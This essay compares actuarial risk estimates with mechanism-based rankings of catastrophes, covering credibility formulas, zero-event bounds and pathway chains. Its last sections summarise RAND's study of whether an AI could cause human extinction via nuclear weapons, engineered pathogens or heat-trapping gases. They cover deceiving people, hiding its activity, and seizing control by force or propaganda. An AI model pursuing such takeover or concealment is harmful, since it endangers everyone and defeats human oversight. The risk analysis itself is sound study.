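# Can rankings of catastrophic risks by mechanism and physical limits replace actuarial estimates?

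## What actuarial estimates and mechanism-based rankings are

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that does harm on a very large scale, such as a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, a nuclear war, or human extinction. Governments, insurers and research institutes compare such risks because they have to divide money and attention among them. The established way to compare risks like hurricanes and house fires is to count how often each has happened, add up what it cost, and project both into the future. Nobody can do that for human extinction, because it has never happened, and the historical record is not much more useful for most of the events that might cause it.

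People who compare catastrophic risks tend to rank them by judgement. They ask how each catastrophe would happen, whether the means exist, and what energy, biology, distance or time would allow. Whether such a ranking can replace an insurer's table of risks depends on what goes into each, though readers can easily mistake one for the other.

An *actuarial estimate* is a probability or an expected loss, with a stated error, derived from the recorded frequency and size of comparable events. (Actuaries make such estimates for insurers and pension funds.) A *mechanism-based ranking* is an order of catastrophes set by judgement, based on how each would happen, whether the means exist and what physical limits allow. It is also called an "editorial ranking" where the authors' own judgement settles the order.

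### From a record of losses to a price

An insurer sells a promise to pay if something happens, and learns what that promise costs only after selling it, sometimes years later. An actuary estimates that cost in advance.

In *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, Werner and Modlin (2016) start with the exposure, the unit of risk that an insurer counts. For home insurance, it is one house for one year. In their example, an insurer has 2,000,000 exposures and receives 100,000 claims, so the frequency, or number of claims per exposure, is 5%. The claims cost $300 million in total, so the severity, or average cost per claim, is $3,000. Multiplying frequency by severity gives an average loss of $150 per exposure, which actuaries call the pure premium.

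The customer pays more than that, because the insurer has expenses and wants a profit. *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of an open textbook for actuaries, gives a simplified formula:

premium = (pure premium + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − variable expense rate − profit rate)

With invented figures of $14 for fixed expenses, 15% for variable expenses and 3% for profit, the $150 becomes $164 ÷ 0.82, or $200.

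The $150 is based on past years, but the price has to cover future ones. Werner and Modlin stress that past costs matter only to the extent that they help estimate future costs. If repairs have become more expensive, the law has changed, or the insurer now covers a different mix of customers, the actuary has to adjust the old losses before using them.

Calculating a frequency also requires deciding which cases to count. The 5% is the frequency for one collection of houses and years, and a different collection would have produced a different figure. Statisticians call the set of past cases treated as comparable a reference class. If a class combines steelworkers on high-rise buildings with office clerks, its average injury rate will be wrong for both. A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer events, and no formula determines how narrow it should be. The Actuarial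 Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* (2013), which governs this step for actuaries in the United States, favors resemblance. Data from elsewhere should share the relevant characteristics of the risk under study, and the actuary should leave out data that do not and cannot be adjusted to do so.

Even in a well-chosen class, the number of claims depends partly on chance. If claims arrive independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical size of its chance variation) is the square root of the expected number. An insurer that expects 100 claims should therefore not be surprised to see 90 or 110, an error of 10%. With 100,000 expected claims, the standard deviation is about 316, or 0.3%. Only a large insurer can estimate its claim frequency fairly accurately from its own records.

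### How much weight a record earns

The small insurer's solution is to mix its own experience with something steadier. Actuaries have had formulas for this since Albert Mowbray asked in 1914 how much payroll an insurer had to cover before its results became dependable. The usual form is

estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × other rate

where Z, the credibility, is a weight between 0 and 1. The "other rate" might be last year's price or the average for the whole industry.

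The oldest and most widely used way to set Z is the limited-fluctuation method, which gives a record full weight when there is a 90% chance that the observed rate lies within 5% of the true one. *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions* (Atkinson, 2019) derives the number of claims required. In a normal distribution, 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. If N is the expected number of claims, the standard deviation is √N, so the condition is 1.645 × √N = 0.05 × N. Solving for N gives (1.645 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims.

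A smaller record with n claims gets a weight of √(n ÷ 1,082). The formula uses a square root because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.

| Claims in the record | Weight of the record |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 270 | 50% |
| 1,082 or more | 100% |

So if an insurer has seen 270 claims at a frequency of 6%, and the usual frequency in its industry is 5%, it would estimate its own frequency at about 5.5%.

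The 1,082-claim threshold is a convention. Atkinson also considers a stricter definition, a 98% chance of being within 1%, which requires about 54,000 claims. He remarks that few records would meet it. The threshold also assumes that every claim is the same size. When sizes vary, *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, another open textbook chapter, multiplies it by 1 + (s ÷ m)², where m is the average claim size and s is the standard deviation. If s is twice m, the insurer needs five times as many claims, roughly 5,400. The increase is largest for catastrophes, because their sizes vary enormously. Some of the heavy-tailed distributions that people fit to disasters have infinite variance, so no number of events would meet the threshold.

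At the top of the table, a record with no events gets no weight, so the whole estimate comes from the other rate. That is fine in ordinary insurance. Under a US tax rule that Atkinson describes, a pension plan with fewer than 100 deaths on record has to use the government's mortality table unchanged, and that table is good because it draws on a great many deaths. No comparable table exists for human extinction or for a war between states with large nuclear arsenals. When no relevant experience exists, the Actuarial Standards Board tells actuaries to use professional judgement, with whatever data the subject itself provides, so the actuarial method also relies on judgement for these risks.

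### Eighty years without an event

A record with no events still contains some information. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe has not happened in 80 years, which is about how long nuclear weapons have existed. If its annual rate, r, has stayed constant and each year is independent of the others, the Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing no event in 80 years as e^(−80r).

To find how high r could be before the empty record became surprising, we can set e^(−80r) equal to 5%. This gives r = 0.037, or 3.7% a year, about once in 27 years. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one event by now would have been more than 95%. This value is called a 95% upper limit. It is a bound, meaning a value that the rate does not exceed if the argument holds, here with a one-in-twenty allowance for luck. It should not be quoted as an estimate, because the true rate might be 3% or a millionth of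 that.

The other thing to ask is how well the record separates two particular rates. Take 1 in 100 a year and 1 in 10,000 a year:

- at 1 in 100, the chance of 80 empty years is e^(−0.8), or 45%;
- at 1 in 10,000, it is e^(−0.008), or 99%.

So the record favours the lower rate by a factor of about 2.2, which is very weak evidence. A single toss that comes up heads favours a two-headed coin over a fair one by a factor of 2. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now put 69% on the lower one, while someone who began by thinking 1 in 100 ten times as likely should still put 82% on 1 in 100. The record hardly distinguishes between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, where the factor is 1.008.

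For a catastrophe that kills a billion people, a rate of 1 in 100 per year means an expected 10 million deaths a year, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100,000. An insurer or a finance ministry would need to know which rate applies. It would take 30,000 years without an event to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000 by waiting.

The limited-fluctuation rule gives the empty record no weight because it counts only events, while the Poisson calculation also uses the years without one. A later method, called greatest accuracy or Bühlmann credibility, uses a weight of n ÷ (n + k), where n can be the number of years observed, so quiet years count. Actuaries estimate k from how much the risks in a related group differ from one another, which is routine with thousands of drivers. For a risk to the whole planet there is no such group, so they must also choose k by judgement.

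The estimate also depends heavily on assuming a constant rate, even though the weapons, the states and the alliances all changed over those eighty years. The absence of events may have been luck. Woo (2018), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, objects that actuaries treat past losses as fixed, although history is only one of the ways events could have gone. One of his cases is the December 1994 hijacking of a passenger jet by Algerian terrorists who meant to fly it into the Eiffel Tower. French commandos stormed the plane because an informant had revealed the plan. Woo puts the chance that the informant would have failed at 10% or more. A table of losses leaves out this near miss, which prompted no change to the international rules on hijacking before September 2001.

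The length of the record also matters. Before the magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan in March 2011, an influential estimate had put the maximum for the region at about 8.2. Woo argues that properly examining an earthquake in 869, whose tsunami struck the same long stretch of coast, would have cast doubt on that maximum. A reference class that started in 1900 would not have included the 869 earthquake.

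### What a ranking by mechanism looks like

A mechanism-based ranking starts from an account of how each catastrophe would happen. For example, a technology might kill on a vast scale through a laboratory accident that releases a contagious pathogen, or through a microscopic machine that makes copies of itself out of whatever it touches until nothing living remains. Laboratories already store pathogens, and some have escaped. Nobody has built the self-copying machine, and every copy would need a source of energy and raw material. Someone can rank the accident above the machine on these grounds without using the frequency of either catastrophe. The ranking isn't arbitrary, because someone who disagrees can point to the step they think is wrong.

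Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, published a list of this general kind in September 2026. It gives five ways artificial intelligence (AI) might kill everyone. Walsh ordered them from the vaguest to the most precise, and claimed that this order also runs from the least to the most probable. The ranking is based on his judgement of the mechanisms and the constraints on them. None of the five has happened, so there are no losses to base it on.

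Walsh's claim about vagueness is false if a vague entry is one that covers more possibilities. "AI kills everyone with an engineered virus" cannot be more probable than "AI kills everyone", because every case of the first is also a case of the second. The claim can hold only if the entries are separate causal pathways to the same end and a vague entry is one with part of its mechanism missing.

It is a reasonable rule of thumb when read that way. If someone can name every step, others can check whether each one is possible and whether existing tools could perform it. There may be no way for the deaths to happen if nobody can say how they would. But a precise account may still include a physically impossible step, and an account may be vague only because the science is new. In 1930 nobody could have given more than a vague description of a nuclear weapon, yet two of them destroyed cities in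 1945.

Some assessments by mechanism do not produce a ranking. A researcher at RAND, an American policy research institute, wrote in Scientific American that his team was sceptical of percentages for human extinction, so they asked only whether an AI that tried to kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change could succeed. They found that it would be very hard but could not rule it out.

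### Frequencies, beliefs and positions in an order

Werner and Modlin's 5% is a frequency, calculated by dividing 100,000 claims by 2,000,000 exposures. When a person says there is a 5% chance of AI killing everyone, the 5% is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly they expect the event. It can't be a frequency, because there is only one humanity and no record of earlier trials. In discussions of AI, this degree of belief is nicknamed p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes the complaint that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

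That may well be a fair account of where many of the figures come from, but it is a weaker reason for ignoring them. A belief can rest on good or bad evidence, and anyone who states one as a number has to obey the same arithmetic as someone counting claims. Actuaries can use such beliefs too. The Bayesian method, as Atkinson describes it, combines a prior opinion about an unknown quantity with the observed data, though he adds that actuaries have made little use of it so far. The 80-year example worked this way. The even starting odds were an opinion, and the factor of 2.2 came from the record and the assumption of a constant rate. Two actuaries who start from different opinions will finish close together if they have thousands of claims to work with, but nearly as far apart as they began if there have been no events.

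A ranking does not require numbers of either sort. A ranking that places catastrophe A above B and B above C is consistent with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 1%, but also with 0.003%, 0.002% and 0.001%. An insurer could not price coverage for A from the ranking alone, because it would have no probability to multiply by the size of the loss. A government could not tell from A's position whether A deserved a large budget or none.

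### A difference of degree

Actuaries use judgement as well as counts. *Ratemaking* (2001), an older Casualty Actuarial Society textbook, describes even the most refined insurance rates as the product of both statistical methods and professional judgement. The examples above involve judgement in the choice of reference class, in the 90% and the 5% behind the figure of 1,082, and in the "other rate" that receives the weight not given to the record.

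Actuarial estimates for natural disasters rely even more on mechanism. Until about 1990, American property insurers usually allowed for catastrophes by taking the ratio of catastrophe losses to other losses over the previous twenty or thirty years. Such a short record can easily miss rare disasters, since a storm that occurs once in a hundred years on average has a 74% chance of not occurring in any given thirty years. According to the Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 39* (2026), Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994 demonstrated the limits of relying on loss records alone, and the disasters of that period bankrupted several insurers. Insurers now also use catastrophe models, which combine the physics of storms and earthquakes with the historical record.

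Where data are insufficient, the draft also allows an actuary to use scenario analysis, which works through one possible event or a sequence of them and may be a narrative without calculations. The Board lists cyber-attacks and pandemics among the catastrophes covered, and mentions advances in AI as a possible new source of catastrophic liability claims. An actuary who wrote a narrative scenario about AI under this standard would be doing something fairly similar to what Walsh did. But the actuary would still have to give the client an estimate of future costs, however rough, and document the data, methods and assumptions well enough for another qualified actuary to judge whether the work was reasonable.

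## Defining each catastrophe and tracing how it would happen

An insurance policy specifies which events it covers and for how long, so an actuary knows what to count. Lists of catastrophes are often less specific, with entries like "nuclear war" and "AI" that are topics more than events. Two people who agree about what will happen can still rank these entries in opposite orders, because one is ranking by the risk of a million deaths and the other by the risk of extinction.

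### How much harm counts

A severity threshold is the stated amount of harm above which an event counts as a catastrophe. Seth Baum of GCRI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, pointed out in a 2020 paper that the probability of a catastrophe depends on where this threshold lies, since it is the probability that some event exceeds it. For nuclear war, an analyst has to ask how likely the war is and also how bad it would be:

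P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(harm reaches the threshold, given the event)

Influenza shows how large the effect can be. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study of six global risks that RAND carried out for the US Department of Homeland Security, give these odds for a flu pandemic:

| Severity | Deaths per 10,000 people | Chance in a given year |
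|---|---|---|
| Like the 2009 swine flu | 0.2–0.8 | 3% |
| Nearly 6 million deaths worldwide, or more | 8 or more | 1% |
| As deadly as the 1918 flu, or worse | 111–555 or more | under 0.02% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 150. Compared with a catastrophe that has a 0.1% annual chance, flu would rank first under the two lower thresholds and second under the highest.

Published thresholds for a catastrophe vary widely. Willis and colleagues discuss a paper submitted to the United Nations that sets the threshold at more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Cancer kills about 10 million people every year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so this definition makes sense only with an unstated condition that the event is new or sudden. That condition seems to exclude the gradual harm from climate change. Extinction also has more than one definition,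 since some researchers count it from the point where fewer than 5,000 people remain.

Baum was replying to Beard, Rowe and Fox, whose *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* surveyed ten ways of quantifying such risks. They set the collapse of civilisation as their minimum severity, but noted that the studies in their survey assessed threats at different severities and that some did not consider severity specifically. Combining the results of such studies in one list therefore means comparing different events.

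In *Existential Risk Assessment*, their reply to Baum, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) also cautioned that a term like "existential catastrophe" can express a value judgement as well as a description. One common definition is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under that definition, people would have to agree on which futures are worth having before they could say whether a permanent worldwide dictatorship qualifies. Defining a catastrophe by its death toll avoids that argument but ignores every other kind of harm.

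Even when a threshold is clear, it can be hard to know which events would cross it. GCRI's *Risk & Decision Analysis*, an overview of the institute's research, describes asteroids as arguably the best understood global catastrophic risk, but Baum found that the human consequences of the larger collisions are poorly understood. If the threshold is 10 million deaths, the only unknown is how many people the collision would kill, whereas if it is the collapse of civilisation, we also don't know how many deaths a civilisation can withstand.

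### The period, the countermeasures and the kind of order

The ranking can also change with the period it covers. Suppose one catastrophe has a steady 0.1% chance each year, while another can't happen for ten years but has a 0.3% annual chance after that. The first is more likely over the next decade (1% against zero), but the second is more likely over thirty years (about 6% against 3%). The US law that led to the RAND assessment covers risks over the next thirty years.

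Assumptions about countermeasures also affect the ranking. In 1991 the authorities evacuated 85,000 people before Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines, which saved an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 lives. For a large asteroid, people can expect years or decades of warning, and NASA has tested a way of deflecting one. Someone who assumes that a deflection mission would succeed will rank asteroids lower than someone who assumes no mission. Either assumption can be useful, but the ranking should use the same kind of assumption for every entry, so that a catastrophe doesn't rank lower just because its entry assumes a defence and the others don't.

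The author must also say what the catastrophes are ranked by. Willis and colleagues give rough average intervals between asteroid impacts of three sizes. The death tolls below are invented to show the effect of combining them with those intervals.

| Diameter | Average interval | Deaths per impact (invented) | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 100 years | 10,000 | 100 |
| 300 metres | 100,000 years | 5 million | 50 |
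| 3,000 metres | 10 million years | 4 billion | 400 |

Ranking the three asteroids by likelihood puts the smallest first and the largest last. Ranking them by harm reverses the order. Ranking them by expected harm (likelihood multiplied by harm) puts the largest first, the smallest second and the middle one last.

Once these terms are settled, an entry might read "an infectious disease that kills at least 10 million people within five years, starting before 2056, with vaccines and surveillance as they are today, ranked by likelihood". The wording is clumsy, but it lets people debate the entry's rank knowing that they all mean the same risk.

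### Counting the same deaths twice

The six subjects of the RAND assessment overlap. Willis and colleagues say that AI amplifies the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. If a terrorist used an AI system to design a contagious virus, the deaths would belong under both "AI" and "pandemics".

Suppose that four mutually exclusive pathways have these invented probabilities:

- a natural pandemic, 1%;
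- a virus that people engineer without AI, 1%;
- a virus that people engineer with AI, 2%;
- AI by some other means, 1%.

The total is 5%, but a list that gives pandemics 4% and AI 3% adds up to 7% because it counts the AI-designed virus twice. Counting the virus once corrects the total, but the ranking then depends on which category includes it. Pandemics lead by 4% to 1% if the virus is counted as a pandemic, and AI leads by 3% to 2% if it is counted under AI.

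How finely the list is divided can also change the ranking. A 3% risk ranks above a 2% risk, but if the author splits it into three pathways of 1% each, the 2% risk moves to the top. Ranking pathways instead of topics, and assigning each pathway to only one entry (by its starting event, for instance), prevents double counting. The author still has to choose how finely to split the pathways, and so should state which entries are parts of a larger risk.

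### Writing a pathway as a chain

A pathway is one causal route from a starting event to a catastrophe of the stated size. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) objects that people mostly describe extinction from AI vaguely, without the steps that would lead there from today's systems. Chin proposes specifying a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence, then using a flowchart to fill in the steps between them. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

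Each step should be something that could fail. Willis and colleagues divide a biological attack into five steps, from acquiring the pathogen to deploying the weapon, and say that failure at any one of them would probably stop it. For a chain with four steps, A to D, the probability is

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

It is easy to forget that each step's probability should be estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. If the four steps each have a probability of 0.1 and are independent, the chain has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

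Now suppose step A is a rich and determined group deciding to try. Its money and persistence would help with every later step, so say that A raises the probability of each one to 0.7. The chain now has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, which is about 3.4%, or 343 times as high as before.

Each later step can still look like a 10% step when considered on its own. If a step has a 70% chance when the group exists and a 3.3% chance when it doesn't, its overall chance is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.033, or about 10%. Four specialists could each give the correct figure for their own step, and multiplying those figures would still give a result that is wrong by a factor of more than 300.

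Dependence can also make the whole chain less likely. If a clumsy first step alerts the police and lowers the probability of each later step to 5%, the probability of completing all four falls to 1 in 80,000. If we know only that each of the four steps has a 10% probability on its own, the probability of the whole chain could be anything from zero to 10%.

The upper end of that range is useful as a bound. A chain can't be likelier than its least likely step, because the whole chain happens only if that step does. This holds however the steps depend on each other. If someone can show that one step has at most a one-in-a-million chance, the whole pathway also has at most a one-in-a-million chance.

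An analyst can manipulate the estimate by changing the number of steps. Ten steps with a 50% chance each give a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Splitting each step in two and giving each half a 50% chance lowers that to about 1 in a million for the same scenario. Each half should get about 71%, so that the two together still have a 50% chance.

### Looking for the routes nobody listed

The bound applies to only one route to the catastrophe. The catastrophe is at least as likely as its most likely route, and further routes raise the total. For example, fifty mutually exclusive routes, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, add up to 0.5%. Finding that the three best-known routes are all improbable is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the catastrophe is improbable.

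A fault tree, one of the methods GCRI applies to global catastrophes, helps analysts find the different ways a catastrophe could happen. The analyst puts the harm at the top, say "worldwide food production fails for several years", and works backwards. The next level lists the alternatives, any one of which would be enough: something blocks the sunlight, a disease kills the main crops, or farms lose their fuel and fertiliser. Each alternative has its own causes, some of which must occur together. At every level the analyst has to ask how else the event above could happen, which someone telling a single story has no reason to do. An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from a starting event to its possible outcomes.

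These trees suit pathways with definite steps. Chin contrasts these pathways with non-linear ones, in which small failures interact and make each other worse. For example, a minor disruption in a tightly optimised supply chain might set off feedback that brings down the whole system. The steps in such catastrophes are hard to specify, so a ranking built entirely from step-by-step pathways will tend to omit them.

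Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, offer another way to search. They divide each scenario into three components:

- a critical system that fails, such as the food supply, the climate or the human body;
- a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, such as wind, air travel or something that copies itself;
- a failure to prevent or contain the other two, whether by individuals, institutions or whole groups of states.

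If a large asteroid hits because we lack the technology to deflect it, a dust cloud spreads worldwide and the loss of sunlight undermines the food system. Avin and colleagues placed eight scenarios in a table with critical systems along one side and spreading mechanisms along the other. Asteroids, supereruptions and nuclear war share a mechanism, since all three could block sunlight and cause mass starvation. A way of producing food without sunlight would therefore help against all three.

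The empty cells may be more useful than the full ones for ranking catastrophes. Each is a combination of system and mechanism that appears in none of the eight scenarios, and the analyst can ask whether a catastrophe could happen that way. The scenarios can be divided further by the failures to prevent or contain the threat. Preventing a pandemic that began because a government underfunded animal surveillance would have required different measures from preventing one that escaped from a laboratory.

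Avin and colleagues admit that even an exhaustive search of the table would not rule out surprises. They also warn that a measure that helps against several scenarios doesn't automatically deserve priority, because priority also depends on probability, effectiveness and cost. A cell might be crowded only because someone has divided one danger into several scenarios.

### The earthquake and the flood

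Spelling out a pathway makes it easier to check but also tends to make it more believable. In April 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about possible events in 1983. Half estimated the chance that a massive flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned that many. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

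A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman, who published an experiment on this mistake in 1983, called judging the narrower event more likely the conjunction fallacy.

Professionals did no better. The two psychologists put a similar question to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave a 0.47% chance to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on these results, points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody in the first group could have taken theirs to mean a suspension without an invasion.

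The scenario "a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a virus and releases it in six airports" is easier to picture than "a pandemic kills 10 million people". The detail about the airports may make it feel more likely, even though added details can only make a scenario less likely. People who share Walsh's view that precise accounts are more probable are especially prone to this mistake. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were good for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but potentially very misleading as the main way to judge its likelihood. They added that people favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A ranking of catastrophes would therefore tend to favour well-told scenarios over the many unlikely ways a catastrophe could happen that nobody has written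 up.

Some of their other experiments suggest a remedy. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55, 65% of the students gave the higher figure to the narrower group. That share fell to 25% when they asked how many men out of 100 instead, and to 11% among students who also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Someone ranking catastrophes could similarly judge the broad event next to the detailed one and ask how many of 1,000 possible futures contain each. This may work less well than it did for heart attacks, because nobody can survey possible futures.

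### RAND's six storylines

The RAND team wrote accounts of this kind for AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues worked from published research and organised each account around a common set of questions:

- What natural and human processes create the risk, and by which pathways?
- How many people might die, and what would happen to ecosystems, to economies and governments, and to people's ability to live well?
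- When would the harm arrive, and will the risk change in the next ten years?
- What have people done to reduce the risk, and what else could they do?
- How good is the evidence?

They included harms other than death because they thought an event with comparatively few deaths could still be a catastrophe if it brought civil society to a halt.

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not centring the assessment on probabilities. First, evidence is lacking because AI is new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind rapid, extreme climate change. Structured interviews with experts would probably not make up for this where a risk is very new or very poorly understood. Second, the six risks arise from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

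A "storyline" describes the processes that lead to a catastrophe and their consequences. It separates the parts of the causal chain that people understand from the parts they don't, and it shows where someone could intervene. Planners can also test their plans against it.

The lack of evidence is a good reason to distrust a single figure, but a weaker reason to give no figure, because even a very wide range shows how little anyone knows. The differences between the six risks seem less of an obstacle, since insurers learn about house fires and earthquakes in quite different ways and still express both in dollars. Including a probability loses information only if it replaces the storyline, and a report can include both.

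Baum's reply to Beard, Rowe and Fox offers the RAND team more support. As GCRI summarises it, a number arguably matters only if it affects a decision, and an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Good numbers also take a lot of work. Of the ten methods in the survey, those that did well on rigour, usefulness and the handling of uncertainty tended to be the hardest to use. Beard and colleagues accepted this trade-off but thought the field could easily improve both the quality of its methods and their ease of use.

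Willis and colleagues did report likelihoods where they could:

| Risk | Likelihood reported |
|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions |
| Asteroids and comets | From every 100 years (city-sized damage) to every 10 million years (global damage) |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% |
| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; over 4°C, under 1% |
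| Pandemics | No overall figure; annual odds for influenza |
| Supervolcanoes | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year |

The figures in that column can't be turned into a ranking because they measure different things. The nuclear figures are for any nuclear war in a century, the climate figures are for temperatures, and the asteroid figures are for asteroids of a certain size. The team did not rank the six by likelihood either, but did place them on a chart of geographic reach against quality of evidence.

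The supervolcano figure is the most precise. A supereruption throws out about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, at least 100 times as much as Pinatubo did in 1991. The most recent was at Taupō in New Zealand, about 26,000 years ago. Estimates of the average interval between supereruptions have ranged from 714,000 years to 14,300, and have become shorter as researchers have allowed for deposits that have eroded away or not been found. One recent estimate from the rock record is 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000. The lowest, 14,300, comes from sulphur layers in polar ice that suggest three supereruptions between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago. Willis and colleagues settled on roughly 15,000 years, which gives the annual rate of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵.

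This is the kind of calculation an actuary would make, but it uses only three supereruptions. If supereruptions follow a Poisson distribution, a count of three has a standard deviation of about 1.7, or 58% of the count. Under the 1,082-claim rule, three events get a weight of 5%. Willis and colleagues also call 15,000 years both the best estimate of the interval and a lower bound on it. If it is a lower bound, the annual rate is at most 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ and may be a good deal lower.

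The rate also covers only the first step, the eruption itself. The eruption would put between one and ten billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form droplets that reflect sunlight. The world might cool by 1 to 2°C for up to three years, and harvests would fail. Willis and colleagues estimate that hundreds of millions to billions of people would die. They have low confidence in that range because most of the available numbers are speculation or rules of thumb without rigorous analysis. So although the frequency of supereruptions comes from geology, the chance that one would kill a given number of people is largely a matter of judgement.

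If supereruptions happen about once every 15,000 years, the probability of a catastrophe that begins with one is at most about 0.2% over thirty years, regardless of what happens to harvests. That limit does not apply to an entry called "volcanoes", which would also include smaller eruptions. Eruptions one size smaller occur once or twice every thousand years, which gives them a 3% to 6% chance of happening within the same thirty years, and one near a large population might cross a threshold of 10 million deaths.

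## Using physical limits and past survival to narrow the list

The 0.2% limit on supereruptions came from counting past eruptions. Most pathways have no past events to count, but an analyst can still look for limits in physics and in past survival.

A hazard's mechanism limits the harm it can do, because it has only so much energy, matter, distance or time to work with. A poison, for example, can't kill more people than there are lethal doses of it, whatever its owner intends. The length of time that people have survived a hazard limits how likely it can plausibly be to cause extinction in any given year. If natural hazards had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending our species each year, we would almost certainly not be here after 200,000 years.

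A physical limit can rule out a mechanism at one level of severity but not at a lower one. If nuclear war can't kill everyone, it doesn't belong on a list of extinction risks, but it may still rank first among events that kill a billion people. Past survival can rule out a high rate for an old hazard, but not for one that people invented last year. Engineers already use physical limits where records are short, for example when they design a dam for the heaviest rain the atmosphere could produce.

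### RAND's three ways to kill everyone

A RAND study published in 2025 examined whether AI could kill everyone. Vermeer (2025), one of the three researchers, described their approach in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation.

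Vermeer's team started with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have just over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer says that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, since less ash might still kill everyone. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

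Pathogens were harder to exclude. A disease that killed 99.99% of the roughly 8 billion people alive would leave about 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, the disease would have to kill 99.99994% of humanity. A pathogen that kills 99.99% of the people it infects would leave more than 800,000 survivors unless it infected everyone. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect or kill each of them.

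Physical limits did not rule out extinction by the third route, climate change. Carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere habitable, and factories already make more plastic than that every year. According to the extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, though they were unsure how AI would contribute to it. They could neither establish that extinction from pathogens was likely nor rule it out.

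So physical limits excluded one of the three routes. The gas route is difficult because it requires building and running the factories without being stopped, and this could become easier as technology improves.

Vermeer adds that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missiles or chemical plants;
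- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it had died.

He says it needs all four to succeed. A low limit on any one would therefore apply to all three routes. Nobody has established such a limit, and he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The verdicts also treat each weapon separately. There are now roughly 670,000 people for every nuclear warhead. If a pathogen had already reduced humanity to 800,000, there would be 67 for every warhead. An attacker would still have to find the survivors, but the argument that there are too many people for the warheads to kill would no longer hold. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, the RAND team conceded that a capable adversary might well combine several methods. They added that a small surviving population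 would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory objected that the team had given no reason for an advanced AI to restrict itself to these three methods. It also pointed out that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI might gain control by a similar show of force, or through propaganda and hired help. It could then cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

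If an AI could do this, most of the limits in the RAND study would no longer matter. An AI with centuries to reach every remote island by other means would not need a pathogen that got there within weeks. The reply also points to a weakness in the study's design, since a hypothesis about all possible scenarios can pass three tests and still be false.

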